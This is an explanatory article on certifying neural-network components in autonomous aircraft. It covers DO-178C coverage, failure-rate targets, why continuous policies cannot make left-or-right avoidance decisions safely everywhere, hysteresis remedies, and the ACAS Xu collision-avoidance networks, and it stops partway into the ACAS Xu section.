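# Certifying machine-learned components in autonomous aircraft

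## How aircraft software is approved, and what a learned component changes

To certify an aircraft, a public authority examines its design and confirms that it meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. A design that passes receives a type certificate. The examination covers software as well as the wings and engines. The software's developer writes down what the program must do, then shows that the code does all of it and nothing else.

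A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming it. It can do things that nobody knows how to program well, like finding a runway in a camera image. But fitting produces no written reasoning for a reviewer to check, so the developer cannot offer the usual proof, at least in its usual form. Engineers and regulators have spent more than a decade working out what could replace it.

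### From a hazard to a line of code

The rules are short, and the one that matters most here requires aircraft systems to "perform their intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions" (quoted in *AFE 87*, Redman, Ward and Carrico's 2020 report of an industry project on certifying machine learning). The authorities accept two guidelines as a way of showing compliance, though neither is law. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of the whole aircraft and its systems. SAE first published it in 1996 and issued the current revision, ARP4754B, in December 2023, but much of the literature on learned components still cites revision A, from 2010. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers software.

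Under ARP4754, before considering software, engineers list what the aircraft must do, ask how each function could fail, and sort the failures into five classes by their worst effect: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor, or no effect on safety. The class sets the development assurance level, which is how rigorous the development must be, from A for catastrophic down to E for no effect on safety. The level then passes from the function to the system that performs it, and from the system to each item of software and hardware in it. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, uses these three tiers as its framework.

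A thrust reverser turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway. If it opens in flight the aircraft may crash, so engineers would class that failure as catastrophic, and the software that guards against it would normally get level A. They may give an item a lower level if redundancy elsewhere protects the function. A high-level requirement might be that the reverser stays locked unless both main wheels are on the ground. Developers derive more detailed low-level requirements from this, then write code to meet them, here perhaps a single line with the condition "left wheel down and right wheel down". Traceability means that a reviewer can follow this chain from the hazard to the line of code and back.

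Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. The coverage requirements get stricter from level C to level A. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both ways. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the reverser, this takes three tests: both wheels down, only the left one down, and only the right one down.

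Suppose a programmer left in a branch that unlocks the reverser whenever a maintenance flag is on. No requirement mentions the flag, so no test derived from a requirement runs that branch. The coverage tool reports that the branch never ran, and the developer has to justify or delete it. Requirement-based tests support the claim that the code does what it should, and coverage adds support for the claim that it does nothing more. Redman and colleagues see this combination as the foundation of the whole scheme.

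### The one-in-a-billion figure

For a large transport aeroplane, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the authorities' guidance puts on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. EASA's guidance on rule 25.1309 explains the rough reasoning behind this number. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, which leaves one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures together. The authorities then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potential failures that could destroy it, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance. The figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, as an average over the flight. For the simplest single-engine piston aeroplanes, the FAA's guidance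 has allowed one in a million.

No developer can reach the billion by flying and counting. Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate *p* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−*pT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate lies below *p*, the developer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

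e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

If *p* is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft flying continuously about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft 340 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Any change to the software restarts the count, because the earlier hours tested the old version.

| Worst effect of the failure | Level | Target rate per flight hour, large aeroplanes | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Code coverage under DO-178C |
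|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | Statements, decisions, single conditions |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | Statements, decisions |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Statements |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | None |
| No safety effect | E | None | None | None |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot feasibly establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Redman and colleagues rely on this argument when they rule out certifying a learned component by tests alone. Butler and Finelli also showed that using two separately written programs does not avoid the problem. If the programs failed independently, each would need only a modest failure rate, because the chance of both failing at once would be the product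 of the two rates. But establishing that independence at such low rates would take the same infeasible amount of testing.

A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would get through 3 billion hours in about four months. But those hours would be evidence only about the simulated world. To apply them to the real one, the developer would have to show that the simulator leaves out nothing that could cause a real failure at a rate of one in a billion, which is the original problem again.

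Engineers calculate failure probabilities for sensors, pumps and power supplies, but not for software. Redman and colleagues point out that the safety assessment treats software in purely qualitative terms and assumes that development at the right level has kept out any design error that could matter. The software part of the one-in-a-billion claim for a modern airliner therefore depends on requirements, traces and coverage, which a learned component disrupts.

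### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. It consists of layers of units called nodes. Each node takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.8 and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.3, which the node passes on. If the second input is 2 instead, the sum is −0.5 and the node passes on zero. The example network in Redman and colleagues' paper has three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes and two outputs, which gives it 102 weights and 20 biases, and a network that processes images can have millions.

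Training sets these numbers. Engineers collect examples with known right answers, such as pictures of runways with the corners marked. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The engineers use a second set of examples, the validation data, to choose among candidate networks. They then use a third set, the test data, to test the chosen network on examples not used to train or select it. (Aviation engineers also use "validation" to mean checking that the requirements are the right ones.) Finally, they freeze the network. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in the NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, call the result a static model because its parameters and structure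 then stay the same, both on the test bench and in the aircraft.

The source code of such a network consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and a file of numbers. The loops are easy to check, but they would be the same whether the network was trained to find runways or to sort photographs. Nearly any input runs nearly every line, so the developer achieves statement coverage with little effort, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from it. If training had produced the equivalent of the maintenance flag, such as an odd combination of pixels that unlocks the reverser, no unexecuted line would reveal it.

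Researchers have proposed replacements for coverage, such as neuron coverage, which is the share of nodes that a set of tests activates. Redman and colleagues reviewed several such measures and found that each group defined its own, with little connection to established coverage measures. They also compare pruning to the removal of dead code. In pruning, engineers remove the weights that contribute least, often more than 90% of the total, with little loss of performance. The comparison seems generous to pruning. Programmers delete dead code because no requirement calls for it, whereas pruning removes weights that hardly affect the output, so it may well keep a weight that does harm in one situation.

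### Where the chain breaks

According to Redman and colleagues, learned components disrupt the established approval scheme because data take the place of requirements and a component's structure no longer explains its behaviour.

Nobody can write some requirements, such as the specification of a pedestrian or of a runway in rain. A developer can write "the component shall detect the runway", but the detail below that level comes from the training examples, which give no guarantee about inputs they don't include. The examples can also contain patterns that nobody meant the component to learn. Redman and colleagues describe a military classifier that learned to separate enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because the enemy photographs were taken on overcast days. The story is probably apocryphal (the reference they give for it has "urban legend" in its title), but networks can learn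 in this way, and a human reviewer may miss it because a network can respond to features of an image that people do not notice. Redman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. In 2024, Agogino and colleagues wrote that the data should at least be representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but they left open how much evidence would be enough at a given level of criticality. Regulators now call the activities meant to supply that evidence learning assurance.

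A reviewer can extract every weight and connection in a neural network and still have no description of its intended behaviour. Because reviewers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, they lack support for the claim that the component does only what its requirements specify. Mathematical proof can provide some of that support for small networks, but in 2020 the methods could not handle networks that process images.

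The problem also affects the design of the surrounding system. Aircraft carry duplicate computers because hardware wears out and fails at random, and running the same program on all of them is acceptable only because everyone trusts the program. Two copies of one network will make the same mistake on the same picture. Designers could train several different networks and have them vote, but Redman and colleagues doubt that anyone can ensure enough independence between them, which is Butler and Finelli's objection in a new setting. Redman and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that is right 93% of the time. At one picture per second, it makes about 250 errors an hour. Not every error endangers the aircraft, but this rate is so far from one in a billion that hardly anyone proposes to rest the safety case on the network's accuracy alone.

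Redman and colleagues call the existing guidelines necessary but insufficient, and note that DO-178C still fits the code that runs the network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, go further. They analysed the current standards and concluded that a developer can meet every objective for a low-criticality learned system, given certain assumptions about how the development runs. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the objectives that a network cannot meet in any meaningful way, above all structural coverage, are the ones that drop out towards the lower criticality levels. Any disagreement is about how critical a system can be before those objectives apply.

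One remedy is to limit the conditions in which the component must work. "All foreseeable operating conditions" could include icing, dust, low sun, a scratched lens and so on without limit, so Redman and colleagues suggest adopting the operational design domain used for self-driving cars, which states the conditions in which a system may work. For a car these include places, road types, speeds and weather; for an aircraft they would also include light and traffic. Agogino and colleagues define the domain in terms of the component, as the description of the inputs for which engineers design its behaviour. The domain limits where the aircraft may fly with the component switched on. It also gives "representative" a definite meaning, because data can only represent a stated range of conditions. Stating a domain does not ensure that anyone notices when the aircraft leaves it.

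Another remedy is run-time assurance, in which a simple, conventionally verified monitor watches a less trusted function in flight and switches to a safe alternative when the aircraft nears a set limit. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, traces the idea to Lui Sha, whose Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller fly the aircraft inside an envelope that a certified controller protects. For the image classifier, the monitor would check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from everything, not whether the classifier has named an obstacle correctly. Engineers know how to specify and verify that distance check. The monitor and the fallback then have to meet the full conventional standard for the function they protect.

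### Frozen networks and systems that learn in flight

The question first arose with flight controllers that adjust themselves in the air, a harder case than a frozen network. Engineers have worked on such controllers since the mid-twentieth century, for instance to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, observed that after five decades of research no controller that used learning algorithms had reached commercial service, and he blamed certification. Commercial aircraft instead used gain scheduling, in which the controller switches between settings that engineers worked out beforehand for different speeds and altitudes.

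A series of studies for NASA and the FAA followed. Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013) wrote about the regulatory side for NASA. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) is a survey for NASA by the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT. It identifies the barrier as the premise of certification itself: developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates. A system designed to change its behaviour in service breaks that premise.

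*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), the FAA's own study, numbered TC-16/4, reached a more workable position. It defined an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its surroundings change. NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the technology in the first phase, and the manufacturer Honeywell then examined the software guideline, DO-178C. The Honeywell team found it hard to say how DO-178C applies to adaptive systems in general, because they differ so much, but could say how it applies to a particular one. The team went through the guideline's objectives one by one for an example controller.

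AFE 87, a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), moved the discussion to frozen networks, which engineers train during development and then leave unchanged. AVSI is a research cooperative at Texas A&M University, and the project's members included Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, NASA and the FAA. Redman and colleagues concluded that the first learned components in commercial aviation would be frozen. They gave four reasons against learning in service: the operator loses control over which version is flying, new behaviour can emerge that nobody has assessed, pilots cannot train for a system that keeps changing, and there is no guarantee that it will not learn the wrong thing. Field data can still improve a network, but they recommended that engineers retrain it on the ground, verify it again and have it recertified before it returns to service.

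Freezing the network removes those four problems but fixes neither break in the chain. It does give the reviewer a fixed object to examine. The same input to a frozen network gives the same output, barring faults in the computer. Redman and colleagues are unsure even of this because nobody fully understands the network's internal states, but that seems to confuse repeatability with understanding. The more serious concern, which they also raise, is that a slightly different input may give a very different output.

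By this time the proposed uses had spread well beyond flight control. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had already written about software making the high-level decisions that pilots normally make. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists helping pilots with their tasks and, beyond that, flying without a pilot on board. *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023) describes detecting people on the ground, so that an air taxi can land by itself without endangering anyone and a delivery drone can drop its package at a safe distance from them. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* includes obstacle sensing, which in the air becomes sense-and-avoid (detecting other aircraft and manoeuvring to stay clear), and vision-based navigation, where the aircraft works out its position by recognising the terrain below. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine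 Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, adds perception in poor visibility.

The rigour demanded of a neural network would vary widely between uses, and it depends less on the network than on who or what can correct its errors. On today's airliners, the pilot is the last resort when something goes wrong. A network that points out a runway to a pilot who can also see it may belong at a low assurance level, but the same network may belong at level A if it steers an aircraft with nobody in the cockpit.

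## Why some flight decisions must jump, and why that makes assurance harder

Even with a frozen network, engineers need to know how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. In most flight functions the right output changes gradually, so if the aircraft drifts a metre further from the runway centreline, the correction should grow a little. But an aircraft flying straight at a balloon has to turn left or right, and a centimetre's difference in its position can determine which. A neural network's output changes gradually by construction, and most arguments for generalising from a set of tests assume a function whose output does.

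### Continuity and slope limits

A function is continuous at an input if small enough changes of that input change the output by as little as anyone likes. At a discontinuity the output jumps, however small the change. Continuity alone still allows very steep slopes, so engineers often ask for more. A function *f* has a Lipschitz bound *L* if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* |*x* − *y*|

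If a steering function's commanded turn rate can change by at most 0.5 degrees per second for each metre the aircraft moves, then moving the aircraft 2 m changes the turn rate by at most 1 degree per second. No such bound can hold across a jump, because the output changes by a fixed amount however short the distance.

The usual kinds of neural network all have such a bound. The node in the previous section with weights 0.5 and −0.8 changes its output by at most 0.94 for each unit that its inputs move. Each layer also has a bound, and *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) explains that multiplying these gives a bound for the whole network. Six layers with a bound of 3 each give 3⁶ = 729, though the steepest real slope may be far lower. Engineers can lower the bound. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025)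 does this for a walking robot by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. This makes the controller smoother and less sensitive to noise, but *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that using one bound for the whole input space can rule out the best solution, since some regions need a steeper slope than others.

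### Where flight functions jump

The simplest example of a decision that must jump is whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. With crossing traffic, the choice is whether to go first or let the other aircraft go first. On approach, the aircraft must either land or go around, because it cannot safely combine the two. A collision-avoidance system that scores several advisories and issues the best one, as the ACAS Xu networks do, switches abruptly from one advisory to another where their scores tie for best. Similarly, a detector that reports a runway when its score exceeds 0.5 can change its answer if a few altered pixels raise the score from 0.49 to 0.51.

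Flight controllers also switch modes. Rushby notes that a conventional design often has as many as 30 gain schedules, and that engineers have to certify each one and handle the switching or blending between them. Other jumps come from the terrain, because the height of the ground changes abruptly at a cliff or a mast.

Some of these jumps are only a convenience. Engineers can blend two gain schedules equally, for example, and the aircraft usually flies well enough. But an equal blend of a left turn and a right turn sends the aircraft straight ahead, so the decision has to jump when the aircraft must turn one way or the other.

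### The collision that continuity implies

Suppose an aircraft meets traffic at its own height. Let *x* be the sideways distance in metres at which the traffic would pass if nobody manoeuvred, negative on the left and positive on the right, and let *m*(*x*) be the distance at which it passes with the avoidance system on. The designers consider 100 m enough and want no needless manoeuvres, so the system does nothing when *x* is −100 or +100. Then *m*(−100) = −100 and *m*(100) = 100. If *m* is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem it is zero for at least one *x* between −100 and 100, and the aircraft collide.

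A continuous steering policy makes *m* continuous. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves the key step: if the policy and the equations of motion both have Lipschitz bounds, the vehicle's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started. Because aircraft have size, the starting positions that lead to a collision form a band rather than a single point. If a miss of less than 15 m counts as a collision, and moving the start by 1 m never moves the outcome by more than 100 m, the band is at least 30 cm wide.

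The computer scientist Leslie Lamport made this argument in *Buridan's Principle* (1984), using the example of a car approaching a tree in the middle of the road. He added that the driver can avoid a crash if he is able to stop. The driver slows smoothly according to how close he will come to the tree, and at worst he stops in front of it, undecided. A drone that can hover can do the same, but an aeroplane has to keep flying.

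The argument depends on the rule that the system does nothing about traffic that is already clear. If the aircraft instead moves 200 m to the right every time, then *m*(*x*) = *x* − 200, which runs from −300 to −100 and never reaches zero. But the aircraft then manoeuvres in every encounter, and in some it cuts across in front of traffic that would have passed safely on its right. This rule also moves the problem to larger offsets without removing it. The system will surely ignore traffic that would pass 2 km to the right, so some offset between 100 m and 2 km again ends in a collision. Lamport makes the same point about a driver who always passes to the right of trees and then meets one at the right-hand edge of the road.

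If all traffic flew at the aircraft's own height, the aircraft could avoid it with smoothly changing commands by climbing 100 m when *x* is zero, less as *x* moves away from zero, and not at all at ±100. But traffic comes at different heights too, and continuous commands then leave at least one starting point on a collision course. The proof uses an upright plane through the traffic, at right angles to the flight path. Each starting point is where the aircraft would cross this plane without manoeuvring, and each end point is where it crosses after the system's command. The system does nothing for an aircraft on the edge of a disc with a radius of 100 m around the traffic, so those points stay where they are. If no start inside the disc ended at the centre, one could slide every end point along the line from the centre until it met the edge. This would map the whole disc continuously onto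 its edge while holding the edge fixed. Mathematicians call such a map a retraction, and a theorem closely tied to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that none exists, much as nobody can press a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it.

So no smooth mixture of turning and climbing works either. Lamport proves this for an aeroplane and a balloon, with slightly weaker assumptions. The aeroplane must get past the balloon, and if it starts far enough east, west, above or below, it must pass on that side. Always climbing avoids the problem, but the aircraft must then climb even when it would have passed safely underneath, which takes it up through the height of the traffic. A mast is easier to avoid smoothly because no aircraft passes beneath it. The ring of clear positions therefore has a gap at the bottom, and a climb that increases smoothly towards the middle gets every aircraft over the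 mast, if it can climb fast enough.

### The collision in trained networks

Zou and colleagues looked for this collision in networks they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network towards those that earn a higher reward. Their simulated car had to steer round a stationary obstacle. They trained two continuous policies with standard algorithms, and used their own method to train a third policy that allows jumps. Near the middle of the road, the continuous policies blended left and right and drove straight on. The researchers then started the car on the centre line and 1 cm to either side of it. The policy with the jump got round the obstacle, but the continuous policy they compared it with sometimes failed to. They repeated the comparison with a mobile robot moving at 0.3 m/s. Under the continuous policy, the robot hit the obstacle when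 it started from the centre but avoided it when it started from the sides.

They also prove two general results. If the possible starting positions surround the obstacle and the goal is a region without holes, no continuous policy is safe from every start. In milder cases a safe continuous policy may exist, but it must send every vehicle round the same side of the obstacle, so some take a long detour.

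When tested from random starts, the better of the two continuous policies looked as safe as the policy with the jump. Zou and colleagues explain that the dangerous starts lay in a band less than a centimetre wide. If an aircraft's offsets ranged over 200 m, a 1 cm band would contain one encounter in 20,000. If encounters occurred once per thousand flight hours (an invented figure), the collision rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the allowance for a single catastrophic failure in a large aeroplane. Testing random offsets would take about 60,000 simulated encounters to have a 95% chance of sampling the band at least once.

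The proof suggests a test that needs far fewer simulations. The tester starts with one offset at which the aircraft passes on the left and another at which it passes on the right, tries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still give passes on opposite sides, and repeats. Fifteen simulated encounters narrow a 200 m range to less than 1 cm. The search closes in on the collision if the policy is continuous, or on the jump if it isn't. It assumes that the tester knows which input to vary.

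### Noise at the boundary

The same obstruction appears in control theory in a slightly different form. If a steering rule depends only on the vehicle's current position and changes smoothly with it, the rule cannot bring the vehicle around an obstacle to a goal from every free starting point. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) calls this result well known. The rule must fail from at least one starting point, typically on the far side of the obstacle from the goal, where the pull to the left balances the pull to the right.

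The usually cited construction is from *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990), and it achieves nearly everything the obstruction permits. A navigation function is a smooth landscape with its only low point at the goal and a high rim around every obstacle, and the vehicle moves downhill. *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* explains that the vehicle then reaches the goal from all starts except a set of measure zero, meaning that a random start has no chance of being in it. This would be good enough if measurements were perfect, but *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) points out that arbitrarily small noise or disturbance can widen the set so that its measure is no longer zero.

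A vehicle programmed to turn left on one side of a line and right on the other can still hit the obstacle ahead if its position measurements contain small errors. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues (2006), in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, proved that for any limit on these errors, however small, some sequence of errors within that limit keeps the vehicle near the line until it hits the obstacle. In such a sequence, a vehicle just left of the line measures its position as just right of it and steers right. That takes it over the line, where the next error makes it steer left. It keeps switching back and forth, which engineers call chattering, and on average it goes straight ahead.

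The theorem concerns the worst possible errors, but ordinary errors can also cause a crash. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) tested a trained network that scored five steering commands and chose the best. Their simulated vehicle moved forward through a strip 3 units wide with an obstacle in its path, and they added noise of magnitude 0.1 to its measured sideways position. The vehicle got past the obstacle when it started 0.15 units to either side of the centre, but crashed when it started at the centre.

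### Hysteresis and what it costs

The standard remedy is hysteresis, in which the controller keeps its last choice until the alternative is better by a clear margin. Suppose a sensor measures sideways offset with an error of up to 5 m. After choosing to pass on the left, the system switches to the right only if the reading is at least 10 m to the right, which means the aircraft is actually at least 5 m to the right. Switching back requires a reading of at least 10 m to the left, so the aircraft must actually be at least 5 m to the left. It would have to move at least 10 m to get there, so noise alone cannot reverse the choice.

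Sanfelice and colleagues worked out such margins for a robot arm that carries objects to one of two destinations, 2 units apart. The controller abandons its current destination only when a measure of the remaining distance is 1.3 times larger than the measure for the other one. The arm then tolerates errors of up to about 0.1, whereas with a plain dividing line arbitrarily small errors could hold it in the middle. Later, in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas extended the method to switch between heading for the goal and following the obstacle's boundary in a space of any dimension. In *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance*, Murillo-González and Poveda apply it to a vehicle that uses a learned component to locate itself from images. De Priester and colleagues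 build it into training. They find the line where trajectories diverge, divide the space into two regions that overlap there, train a separate policy for each region, and switch between the two with hysteresis. In both of their examples, the new controller withstood noise that had made the old one fail.

Hysteresis has drawbacks, though. In the offset example, the aircraft may be almost 15 m to the right and still pass on the left, so it needs extra distance and has to begin earlier. The margin also depends on a known limit for the measurement error, which a learned detector may not have. Testing gets harder because the same reading can now lead to "left" or "right" depending on the earlier choice, so a tester has to try every reading with every remembered choice. The first decision of an encounter still jumps, since there is no earlier choice to remember.

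It also works only where both answers are acceptable throughout the overlap. This may explain why Rushby accepts the Simplex arrangement, in which a certified controller takes over at a limit, but calls it impossible to certify an automatic switch from a normal controller to an adaptive one when the aircraft is damaged. In Simplex, designers can set the limit early enough that the certified controller still recovers the aircraft if the switch comes a little late. After damage, as Rushby says, it is almost impossible even to state useful assumptions about what has broken, so designers cannot set a safe margin.

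### Buridan's Principle

Lamport's car and tree illustrate a broader claim that he called Buridan's Principle, after the fable of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. The principle is that no mechanism can turn an input with a continuous range of values into a discrete decision within a bounded time. The state of a physical mechanism after any given time depends continuously on its starting state. So between the starting states that have led to "left" and those that have led to "right", some have not yet led to either.

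The common proposal of adding a third option, such as stopping when in doubt, doesn't remove the problem. Lamport points out that the mechanism then has to decide whether it is in doubt, which is another discrete decision on a continuous input. The same problem arises in run-time assurance, because the monitor has to decide when to switch. Randomness doesn't help either. Random pushes prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but they are as likely to keep a falling ball up as to knock a balanced one down.

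The principle also applies to digital computers. When an external signal changes just as a circuit reads it, the circuit can hang at an in-between voltage, such as 2.5 volts when 0 and 5 volts represent the two answers. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. The solution is to wait, because in a well-designed circuit the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. If it fell tenfold every nanosecond, it would be down to 10⁻²⁰ after 20 nanoseconds. A flight computer that updates its commands many times a second can easily wait that long.

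The principle hardly matters inside the computer, but it matters more for the aircraft as a whole, where a decision can take seconds and only a few may be available. Lamport suspected that drivers occasionally die at railway crossings because they hesitate between two safe choices, but he had no evidence, and he noted that investigators are unlikely to blame a cause they have never thought of. A pilot who hesitates between landing and going around is in much the same position.

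### How a network handles a jump

Suppose the right response to an obstacle straight ahead is a turn of 3 degrees per second, to the left if the aircraft is left of centre and to the right otherwise. The correct command then jumps by *J* = 6 degrees per second at the centre. A network with slope limit *L* needs at least *J*/*L* to get from one value to the other, which is 12 m when *L* is 0.5 degrees per second per metre. Across those 12 m the command is weaker than it should be, and at some point it is zero.

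How much this matters depends on the time available. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 60 m/s towards an obstacle 10 seconds away and has to get 30 m to one side. The command grows as the aircraft moves off centre, so within the 12 m its offset roughly doubles every second, and it fails only if it starts in a band about 13 cm wide around the centre. If the network gave one command and then held it, the band would be 2.2 m wide. With 20 seconds' warning the band is a tenth of a millimetre wide, and with 5 seconds it is nearly 5 m. (These figures assume perfect measurements and an aircraft that responds at once.) The same kind of exponential appears in Lamport's circuits, and it probably explains why the dangerous band in Zou and colleagues' experiments was so narrow. It also suggests that continuity endangers an aircraft mainly when the aircraft detects the obstacle late.

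A steeper network, at 60 degrees per second per metre, narrows the band further, from 12 m to 10 cm. But then an error of 5 cm in the measured position changes the command by 3 degrees per second, so the network can chatter like a programmed jump. Training longer on more examples does not remove this trade-off, because any continuous function must be wrong by at least *J*/2 somewhere near the jump, however good it is on average. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) therefore does not try to approximate such rules equally well everywhere. It requires only that the system, when steered optimally, has zero probability of being exactly at a jump when it acts. That is reasonable if the aim is good average performance, but it does little to support a safety case, because the problems occur in a band around the jump.

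A network that scores each option and picks the highest avoids a weak compromise between them. The scores vary smoothly, but the choice jumps where two of them tie. In the method of Zou and colleagues, the network proposes several steering angles with a weight for each, and the controller uses the angle with the greatest weight. They limit the network's slope during training so that it learns a real switch and not a very steep ramp. Training error moves the boundary where the choice switches. If each score can be wrong by 0.05 and the difference between two scores changes by 0.01 per metre, the tie can shift by 10 m. This may do little harm when the choice is between "left" and "right", because both are about equally good near the tie. When the choice is between "turn" and "clear of conflict", a shift in the wrong direction delays the warning.

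Many recent robot controllers instead generate an action from random numbers, so the same scene can lead to "left" on one run and "right" on another. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves that if the action varies smoothly with the random input, some inputs must still produce unsafe actions between the safe ones. The smoother the dependence, the more often this happens.

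Other researchers try to make jumps easier to learn. *Composite Gaussian Processes Flows for Learning Discontinuous Multimodal Policies* (2025) tests a statistical method on shooting a ball past an obstacle, where the number of workable paths changes from two to three as the ball starts further from the centre. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) presents a method that looks up similar past examples and accounts for how they differ from the present situation. On a test in which neighbouring positions call for opposite actions, it succeeded 57% of the time, against 25% for plain imitation, but an aircraft would need a far higher success rate.

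A more promising design for assurance separates the decision that must jump, such as which side of an obstacle to pass on, from the steering. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) builds on a planner that lists every combination of sides on which a vehicle could pass the relevant obstacles, which is 8 combinations for three obstacles and 1,024 for ten. For each combination, the planner computes a path under constraints that keep the vehicle on the chosen sides. A learned component can instead pick the combination, so that the planner doesn't have to try them all. If the planner enforces the constraints and rejects combinations that have no feasible path, a bad choice should waste time without making the flight less safe.

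### What two passed tests say about the points between them

Suppose the aircraft must turn left at 2 degrees per second or more, and a test at one offset gives 3. With a slope limit of 0.5 degrees per second per metre, every offset within 2 m also passes, so tests 4 m apart leave no gaps if each gives at least 3. Covering 200 m takes 50 such tests. Without the slope limit, two passed tests do not rule out a failure between them, as the centimetre-wide failures reported by Zou and colleagues show.

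The method requires many more tests as inputs are added. Five inputs that each need 50 values require 50⁵, or about 310 million, tests. If the only available limit is ten times too high, like the product over layers, each input needs 500 values and the total grows by a factor of 100,000. The tester can't easily rely on a low average error instead. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026) gives a formula for turning an average error into a limit on the largest error, but with five inputs, halving that limit can require an elevenfold reduction in the average error.

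Both methods need a slope limit, which a controller that switches doesn't have at the switch. The same paper describes some rigorous ways to handle this. One is to check each region between switches on its own and deal with the boundaries separately. Another is to replace the switch with a smooth approximation and account for the difference. Without a step like these, according to the paper, figures from a finite number of samples are only a proxy for the worst case.

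When a network chooses by scoring options, its choice can jump, but the scores can change only at a limited rate. If the best option leads by 0.2 at a tested point and the lead cannot change by more than 0.01 per metre, the same option wins everywhere within 20 m. The developer can clear most of the space this way, except for strips along the ties, where the lead is too small to rule out a switch. In those strips, the developer has to show that both options are safe. In a tie between left and right, both are usually safe far from the traffic, but both may be unsafe close to it.

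## Collision avoidance by neural network, the ACAS Xu case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA sponsored as a successor to TCAS, the system on today's airliners. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises whether its own aircraft, the ownship, should turn. Engineers computed the advisories in advance for a very large number of situations and stored them in a table. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks, and researchers have since tested many of their methods for proving properties of neural networks on these replacements. The case is unusual because the table gives a correct output for every situation it covers, whereas a network that detects runways has no such reference.

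### How the table chooses an advisory

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states of the two aircraft, the actions the ownship can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another a moment later. Given the action, these probabilities depend only on the present state, which is what "Markov" means. The model assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to a turn, so the behaviour with the lowest total penalty avoids collisions without turning for every passing aircraft.

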